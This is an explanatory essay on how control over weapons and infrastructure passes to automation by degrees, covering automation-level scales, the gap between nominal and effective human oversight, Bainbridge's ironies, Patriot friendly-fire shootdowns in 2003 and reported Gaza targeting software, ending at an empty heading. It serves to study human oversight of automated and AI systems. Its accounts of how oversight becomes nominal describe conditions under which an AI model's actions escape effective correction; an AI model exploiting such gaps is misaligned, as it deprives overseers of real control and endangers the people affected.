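# Handing weapons, navigation, communications and space systems to AI by degrees, and what remains of human control

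## How control passes to machines by degrees

Delegating authority to a machine means letting it make a decision or take an action that a person used to, either on its own or unless a person objects. Armed forces and the companies that run ships, power grids, data networks and satellites have done this for decades, mostly in small steps. Each step usually has a sensible reason, such as a machine that can react faster or read more data than a crew. The people in charge usually keep their titles and their right to intervene, but how much they can still influence is a separate question. Engineers and psychologists took it up in the 1970s, long before the present generation of artificial intelligence (AI).

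### One task in five steps

An operator on a gas pipeline, for example, has to close a valve when the pressure in a section climbs too high. At first, an instrument shows her the pressure and sounds an alarm, and she chooses which valve to close and closes it. Then the company adds software that recommends a valve. A later version closes the valve itself once she clicks to approve. Approvals are slow at four in the morning, so the next version closes the valve after thirty seconds unless she cancels. The last version closes it immediately and records the action in her log.

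When software that needed an operator's approval is changed to act unless she vetoes it, she can still open or close any valve, but the default is different. If she is busy, asleep or unsure, a valve the software proposes to close will now close, whereas before it would have stayed open. This is arguably the largest change in the sequence, though it may take only one line in a configuration file.

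A decision-support system analyses data and recommends an action for a person to approve. When software goes from raising alarms to recommending actions, the operator starts from an answer instead of a set of readings, and she has to find a reason to disagree with it. This step looks relatively harmless because the company using the software can still say truthfully that a person makes every decision.

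Practitioners describe an operator's position relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. She is in the loop when each action needs her approval, on the loop when she watches and can intervene, and out of the loop when no person can intervene in time. Her position depends as much on the time she has to intervene as on the system's design. An operator with thirty seconds to veto an action is on the loop, but if an engineer shortens that window to half a second, she is out of it, even though the cancel button is still on her screen.

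### Ten levels and four functions

Most later scales of this kind go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. According to a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The table paraphrases their ten levels as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated them in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000).

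| Level | Division of work between person and computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
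| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without reference to the person |

The pipeline software moves from level 4 to level 7. Between levels 7 and 9, the computer's power to act stays the same and only the reporting changes, so the upper part of the scale mostly measures how much a person is told afterwards. The alarm at the start of the story has no obvious place on the scale, because it helps the operator without offering her any options.

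The model of 2000 addresses that gap by splitting a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function can be automated to a different degree. Software that collects thousands of sensor readings an hour, discards most of them and ranks the rest is highly automated in acquisition and analysis, even if it cannot act. Action can also be automated without the decision. With one experimental manipulator of the late 1970s, an operator could press a single button to have the arm unscrew a nut and drop it in a box. The operator made the whole decision before the machine acted, and could take back control of the arm at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop.

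A claim that a system "keeps a human in the loop" is incomplete unless it specifies which functions involve a human. For example, a person may approve every action but depend entirely on software to select the information they see.

The scale has lasted well as a description but has a weaker record as a guide to what operators will do. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that its inventors never meant it as design guidance. The experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) gave mixed results for the middle rungs, where person and computer work together, and people who generated options jointly with a computer did worse than either did alone. Jamieson and Skraaning, who work in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), agree with their colleague Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex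 systems. Sheridan himself came to doubt that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines. He expects design to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error", according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

Designers of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, have nonetheless created new scales on the old pattern. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its five levels after the user's role, which shrinks from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts those five levels and traces them to the 1978 scale.

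### Nominal and effective control

Nominal control is the formal right to decide, approve or stop, whether or not anyone can use it in practice. The pipeline operator, for example, never loses her right to stop the valve. Effective control is the ability to change the outcome. It requires enough time, the information to judge what is happening, the skill to act on that judgement, and a way to stop the system without unacceptable consequences. If any one of these is missing, the other three are of little use. An expert with excellent displays can do nothing in half a second, and an operator with a whole afternoon to think will probably not press the stop button if doing so blacks out a city.

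Other writers have proposed similar lists. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports an earlier proposal that an overseer is effective only if she has causal power, epistemic access (she can find out what she needs to know), self-control and fitting intentions. The first two correspond roughly to the power to stop and to information. The last two concern the overseer's own state and motives, which the four conditions above leave out. They matter because a supervisor may have everything she needs and still approve cases without checking them properly if her employer rewards speed. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) includes time explicitly, using a definition from earlier work of control as the capacity to make informed choices in adequate time to influence a system. Liu and Xu offer this as a reading of "meaningful human control", the standard that diplomats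 have debated for autonomous weapons.

A person's position on the ladder does not guarantee effective control. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the ways people take part in automated decisions, gives the example of a person in the loop who must click "approve" for every decision but does so without judgement, and so oversees nothing. A colleague on the loop who approves nothing, but has the preparation and the means to monitor and step in, may protect the public better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls oversight effective when it reduces the occurrence and severity of harm. This is a stricter test than the ability to change an outcome, since a person may have that ability and use it badly.

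Designers can overlook the consequences of stopping a system more easily than any other condition, because almost every system has an off switch. At the highest level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency switch. The paper lists what happens after somebody presses the switch as an open question. The answer hardly matters for a program that sorts photographs, but it determines whether the switch is usable at all on a system that keeps an aircraft level or a power grid in balance.

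### Bainbridge's ironies

Skill differs from the other conditions because automation itself erodes it. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London, which deals mainly with process plants but takes some examples from the flight deck. It begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and tries to remove the role by automating whatever he can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could specify, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

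Taking over manual control requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Unused skills decay, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner. He also usually has to take over when something is wrong, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. Bainbridge concludes that he then needs to be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload.

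Knowledge of the plant's current state goes out of date even faster. Operators of manual plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring and must act immediately has minimal information to go on. Compared with those 15 to 30 minutes, the thirty-second veto on the pipeline is very short.

Monitoring an automated system is harder than it might seem. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Plants therefore install alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system has failed. Having operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing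 fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond anyone's control.

A company installs a computer to make decisions because it can consider more factors than a person can, and faster. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator should judge by. Bainbridge calls this monitoring an impossible task. Engineers can make it easier by having the computer decide at a pace and by criteria that the operator can follow, but the computer's method may then be less efficient.

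The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as having very high responsibility and very little to do. Some workers resisted them. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process back to manual.

Her remedies aim to preserve the manual fallback, people's ability to run a system safely when its automation fails or cannot be trusted. Operators could take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. Where that is impractical, they need simulators. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. The most successful automation may require the greatest spending on training, which managers who bought it to save on staff are unlikely to welcome. Operators rarely need to intervene in such systems, so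 their daily work gives them little practice.

The paper argues from plant experience and some small studies. It does not estimate how fast skills fade, and the plants it discusses ran on control rules that engineers had written out. A newer question is whether people who supervise AI lose their skills in the same way. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article of July 2026, argues that they do, and gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing software-drafted contracts and gradually gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out. The article also claims that in many cases today the overseer could no longer do the job unaided, but it gives no count to support this, so the claim is best read as a warning.

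### The arithmetic of review

Time is the easiest of the four conditions to quantify. Suppose a rule requires a person to approve every case before anything happens. One reviewer working an eight-hour shift without breaks has 28,800 seconds. If 200 cases arrive in a day, she can spend 144 seconds on each. If faster software produces 1,440 cases, she can spend 20. An auditor who checks only for a signature on each file will find full compliance with the rule on both days.

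Suppose a proper check takes 144 seconds. At the higher volume, the reviewer can properly check only 200 cases, about 14 per cent of the total. To restore the old standard, her employer would need 7.2 full-time reviewers instead of one. Alternatively, she could spend five seconds on each of 1,340 cases and 221 seconds on each of the other 100. This is probably better than spending twenty seconds on every case, but someone has to pick the 100. If the software ranks the cases, control over which ones a person examines closely also passes to the software.

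Errors are also hard to spot when they are rare. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer who spends twenty seconds on each case will see a mistake about every 33 minutes, slightly longer than the half-hour that people can stay attentive to a quiet display. That limit comes from vigilance experiments, which did not test the review of case files, so the comparison is only suggestive.

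Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it and to miss what the machine did not flag, adds to the problem. The World Economic Forum article refers to flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots did both, with error rates of around 55 per cent even when they had the information to catch the mistake. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the law of human oversight, cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians read scans for a torn knee ligament. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this is a share of errors and not of all readings, it does not show whether the assistance helped on balance. It does indicate that trained people follow a wrong suggestion often enough to matter, even with the image in front of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing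 "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of its approver level.

### Control over actions and control over outcomes

Automatic emergency braking gives a driver less control over the action of braking but more control over the outcome, because she is more likely to avoid hitting the car in front. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 45 metres before a driver who needs a second and a half to react touches the pedal. With an automatic brake that responds in a fifth of a second, it travels only six metres before the brake responds. An autopilot that holds height and heading through a long night involves a similar trade-off. Liu and Xu describe how autopilots and fly-by-wire controls turned pilots from direct operators into people who set the boundaries within which the aircraft flies.

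On this view, people exercise control early, when they choose the goal and the limits and have plenty of time, so counting the decisions they still make measures the wrong thing. Delegation can also make control easier during an emergency. Bainbridge, whose paper supplies much of the case against careless automation, reports an experiment in which manual control was better for a single control loop but the autopilot was better in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. In another experiment, pilots planned more during aircraft emergencies when an autopilot was flying, presumably because they were free to think, though they planned less deeply when the abnormal conditions lay outside the aircraft. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, whatever it cost. She thought engineers should not build a plant if they could not provide such a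 response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

Human intervention also carries risks, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes among the harms that good oversight should reduce. For example, an operator who overrides a correct machine exercises control but makes the outcome worse.

The argument is strong where somebody can state the desired outcome in advance and correct it later, as with "Do not hit the car in front". It is much weaker for instructions that depend on context and judgement, because the machine may achieve something that the person who set the goal did not intend.

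Whether automation is safer also depends on how bad the rare failures are. Suppose, with invented figures, that people doing a task by hand make 100 errors in 100,000 attempts and catch half of them, which leaves 50. An automated system makes one error in 100,000 attempts, and its drowsy, unpractised supervisor catches only one in ten of those errors, which leaves an average of 0.9. Automation is then much safer, even with the weakened supervisor Bainbridge described, unless an uncaught automated error does more than about 55 times the damage of an uncaught manual one. That is conceivable where the same software runs in many places at once.

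## Patriot air defence in 2003: supervision with seconds to decide

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Over two decades, its crews moved from approving each shot to supervising a machine that could fire by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft, killing three aviators. The pilot of another aircraft fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Later inquiries recorded in unusual detail how people supervise an automatic weapon.

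### From radar to launch

A battery has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, a compartment on a truck where two soldiers sit at displays. When the radar detects an object, software classifies it by its flight profile and by whether it answers an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, a coded query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The display then shows a symbol for the type of object, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The soldiers have to supply the context that the software lacks, and they get much of it from battalion headquarters.

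John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system holds fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The pipeline operator's role also changed from approving actions to vetoing them, but she had thirty seconds and was not under fire. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence an engagement under way.

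Engineers adapted the logic of this mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in a more cluttered sky where mistaken identity is more likely. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that units should not use automatic mode.

Ballistic missiles changed that. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre every second, so it comes ten kilometres closer while an operator studies a display for ten seconds. According to Hawley, such engagements are too complex and too brief for a person to run directly. Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army came home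 proud of the system and kept relying on automatic mode.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

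According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time for the same decision at under ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but even a minute is short for a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar.

The software identified anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, meant to cover models from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the Army should have based the criteria on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the engagement. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

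The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from other units, not that the machine was acting alone. In the board's account, the crew launched the missile.

Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence.

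### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at it. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, citing a Central Command briefing, reported that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, says the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". In this case, the pilot made the identification error, after a radar warning and with very little time to decide.

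Other aircrews had already had similar scares. When Patriot radars locked on to them, pilots manoeuvred violently and called controllers frantically to get the lock broken, according to a history by Lambeth quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. The claim is unconfirmed. If it is true, nobody could have vetoed a launch.

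### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, some units left their systems in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. The order to bring a launcher back to ready therefore became the decision to shoot.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier from a mission near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of what happened. One battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched, and White died.

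In Hawley's account, by contrast, electromagnetic interference created a false missile track where there was no object. The tactical director at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare to fire. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire at that moment, and the improvised safeguard meant that an order to prepare caused a launch.

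*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relies partly on unnamed sources, gives a third account. Robert Riggs had travelled with the battery before the incident. His sources said its display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. Pressing one more tab would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check.

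At another battery about 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the second F/A-18 in White's flight changed to that of a missile. The officers there had more time, and after examining the flight data they held their fire despite orders to launch. This is the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison, but the southern battery was also farther to the rear, so its officers were probably under less pressure. Differences between the accounts are hard to resolve because the battalion's data recorders were not working.

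### What the Army's researchers found

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues reviewed the inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched crews train. They traced the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

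Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and training and battle procedures did not account for it. Crews practised routines until they could perform them well and mistook this for readiness. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry judged Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

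The crew's job had changed "by degrees", as Hawley puts it, from operating the system to supervising it, while training and staffing stayed much the same. US policy had required "positive human control" of such systems for roughly 20 years without clearly defining it. In Hawley's experience, officials counted the requirement as met even when control was nominal, with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

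Hawley had argued against using automatic mode for conventional air threats before the Army fielded Patriot, and in 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning of trouble, so he was not a neutral judge. But the Defense Science Board separately reached a similar conclusion. It found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic", designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to a war with 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missile engagements.

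### Software, signals, training or the role itself

Caplin (2004), the British minister who announced the Tornado findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". He was right, but the explanations do not fit both shootdowns equally well.

Missing identification signals explain much about the Tornado shootdown. The Defense Science Board adds that the encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly" across the war, as it had in many exercises. Missing signals explain less about the F/A-18 shootdown, at least in Hawley's version, because an object that does not exist cannot answer an IFF query.

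Misclassification by the software started both engagements, but it cannot fully explain them, because the battery in the south faced the same kind of error and did not fire. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If "hundreds" means only 200, about 4 per cent of the missile tracks on Patriot displays were real missiles, and the Army was training its crews to trust a symbol that was usually wrong. The number of false tracks is also evidence in favour of human supervision. US batteries fired on only two friendly aircraft, so crews must have rejected many false tracks, although some probably vanished before anyone had to decide whether to fire.

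Better training would have helped with both, particularly practice in recognising false alarms. The day after White's death, according to Riggs's sources, officers at the battery that had fired saw fifteen missile symbols at once and had lost contact with the command centre. They had authority to shoot but held fire because they had learned overnight, rather than in training, not to trust the display.

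Hawley doubts that training is enough. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and says he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this work. The evidence supports a somewhat narrower claim. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the formal authority to hold fire, but they had little time, a poor picture of the airspace and no practice in doubting the machine. They could also have been killed if they had held fire and the symbol had been right, and a better-trained crew would have faced the same risk.

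### The case for automatic fire

Defenders of automatic fire can point to Patriot's record in the same war, when its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counts eight successes and one probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or loss of life. Army commanders credited the first interception with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. Hawley himself accepts that a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive together, could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving each shot. He warns that crews can trust automation too little as well as too much.

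The war also provided a crude test of tighter human control. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", in Hawley's words. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, but if it had, the rule could have led to many deaths.

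This is a good argument for automatic fire against ballistic missiles, especially against many at once. It does not show that software should make the final decision on whether an object is a missile when many friendly aircraft are flying. The nine missiles came over 30 days, about one every three days, which is far from a saturation attack. Before an attack, a crew can also set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, load the right codes and narrow the criteria for a threat without slowing the launch.

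### What changed, and what crews do now

*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control called Weapon Safe that the Army added. When it is on, operators must again explicitly approve each engagement rather than veto the ones they want to stop, and they no longer need to put launchers on standby. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended a two-way IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

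Training changed less. By 2017, according to Hawley, instructors were covering incidents like those of 2003 and teaching students to question the system's classifications, but courses were not much longer. Soldiers still moved to other posts before they became truly proficient. In a 2006 test of software meant to fix the problems of 2003, Hawley and his colleagues found that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent.

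Patriot still has its automatic capability. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, lists Patriot among the fielded systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. The paper also argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Patriot's history fits that claim fairly well, though Weapon Safe is a partial exception.

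In June 2025, US and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian ballistic missile attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar without American or Qatari casualties, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid* quotes General Caine on the handful of soldiers who waited there for the attack. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, they had hours of warning and knew which direction to face. CENTCOM praised a "rapid and coordinated response", which does not specify how much of the firing was automatic.

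Friendly fire still happens. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, hours after its strike group began attacking Houthi forces in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some systemic, and reports that a volley of drones and cruise missiles came earlier than expected, adding to the crew's stress.

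## Gaza, 2023 to 2024: approving targets that software proposed

Israeli intelligence officers who approved bombing targets in Gaza in 2023 and 2024 used decision-support systems that only recommended targets. In principle, the officers had more authority than a Patriot crew in automatic mode. They also had more time than the Patriot crews of 2003, who had seconds to decide because a missile might have been heading for them. Yet several of the officers told journalists that their approval had become a formality. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject that account.

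### Buildings and people

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel responded by bombing Gaza on a new scale. Much of what the public knows about the software it used comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call.

The first, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared in November 2023 and draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. It describes Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a program that processes large amounts of intelligence and recommends buildings to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told the news site Ynet that the army sometimes used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021.

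The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, about 430 a day, compared with about 135 a day in 2021. The magazine's sources said that in earlier wars the air force had run out of targets of military value at a rate of 100 to 200 a day. Software like Gospel would help remove that limit, but nobody outside the army knows how many of the 15,000 targets came from it.

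The second investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), relies on six intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to find targets. Lavender marks people rather than buildings. According to the officers, it analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searches for their characteristics in everyone else. It gives almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.

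The officers did not list the characteristics. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and names some, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender used such signs, war would have made them less reliable. One officer said that Palestinians change phones constantly in wartime, and by late 2023 the United Nations counted 1.7 million people in Gaza who had left their homes.

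### The threshold and the twenty seconds

Somebody had to set the threshold score at which a person became a target. An officer whom the magazine calls B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number changed all the time with the threshold. On days without enough targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Whoever lowered the threshold could add thousands of people to the list at once, which no officer reviewing individual cases could do.

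Lowering the threshold probably also made the list less accurate, because the people it added resembled known militants less closely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a high threshold marks 20,000 people, 90 per cent of them militants, and a lower one adds 17,000 more, 70 per cent of them militants. The error rate for the whole list rises from 10 to 19 per cent, even though the software has not changed.

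For about the first two weeks of the war, Lavender was an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. According to the officers, the army then let them adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone. The army thus moved authority to the machine by changing its procedure rather than the technology.

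For suspected junior members of the armed groups, the only human check left was that the target was a man, since the groups have no women in their ranks. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Permission to bomb then depended on an estimate of civilian harm. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man entered his family's home.

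### The Israeli military's account

The IDF told the Guardian that it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The table compares the IDF's position with the officers' claims.

| Subject | Officers' account to +972 Magazine | Reply from the IDF |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | About 37,000 at the peak, according to four officers | The database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
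| Human review | One check, that the target is male; 20 seconds, according to B. | Directives require analysts to verify each target independently |
| Errors | About 10 per cent, from the army's own sample | No figure |
| Civilian harm | Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed for each junior militant, according to two officers | Commanders assess each target individually and do not strike if the expected harm is excessive |

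The two accounts of human review could both be true, since the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did in practice. The IDF's denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He did not call the tool Lavender, so he may have meant a different one.

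In November 2023 the IDF publicised Gospel as a way to produce targets "at a fast pace", and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

All six officers who testified are anonymous. The Guardian published a similar report, but it does not independently confirm their claims because it relied on the same testimony, which +972 Magazine and Local Call had shared with it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the claim that officers had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". It cites Washington Post reporting from December 2024 and attributes the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. If this is right, people had more control than the officers suggested, but the commanders who set the rules held it.

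### How an approval can lose its value

Before the war, the army designated only senior militants as human targets. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was one, and find out where he lived and when he was at home. Officers could do this for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, and officers could not do the same checks for tens of thousands of names. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

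Even a slower check would have achieved little if it still only confirmed that the target was a man. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Listening for a man's voice would catch the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother, which B. described as a common error. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers, so the software had probably learned to treat some civilians as militants, an error that checking a target's sex could not correct.

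Officers also had reasons not to check targets more closely. A member of the unit that produced targets told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. Rejecting a doubtful name would have reduced the count, and no source mentions any reward for doing so.

By their own account, the Israeli officers could have asked for more intelligence on a suspect and held back a strike without endangering themselves, unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Their control was weak mainly because the procedure did not require them to use the information the army had. This makes their control easier to restore, because an army can change a review procedure faster than it can redesign a weapon.

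### Spending the saved time on precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take precautions to reduce civilian harm. Software could help with each of these. A program that finds a suspect's address, phone and contacts in seconds frees an analyst to check who is using the phone now, who else is in the building and whether a strike could wait until the suspect is alone. Software that cross-references records could also flag reasons not to strike, such as a job in civil defence.

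A senior Israeli intelligence official similarly claimed that Gospel allowed precise strikes with "minimal damage to non-combatants". B. defended automation on different grounds. He said that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A grieving or angry analyst can indeed get a target wrong. That is a good reason to let software produce the first list, but not to leave the list unchecked.

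Reviewing the targets would have taken a lot of labour, but it was not obviously impossible. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 people would take 37,000 hours, which 200 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in under three weeks. An hour each might not have been enough, and although the army's target-production unit had hundreds of staff, they had other work. Reviewers could also have concentrated on people just above the threshold, where mistakes are likely to be most common.

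Some officers thought this was a poor use of time. One told +972 Magazine that detailed verification was worthwhile for a senior commander but not for a junior militant, and that in war one has to accept the machine's margin of error. But a strike on a junior suspect's family home can kill as many people as a strike on a commander's, and if the suspect is a civilian, no military advantage offsets their deaths. The investigation also found that officers sometimes bombed a house when the suspect was not inside, because they had not verified his location in real time. A few more minutes of checking before each strike might have prevented some of those attacks.

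### What experiments show about following the machine

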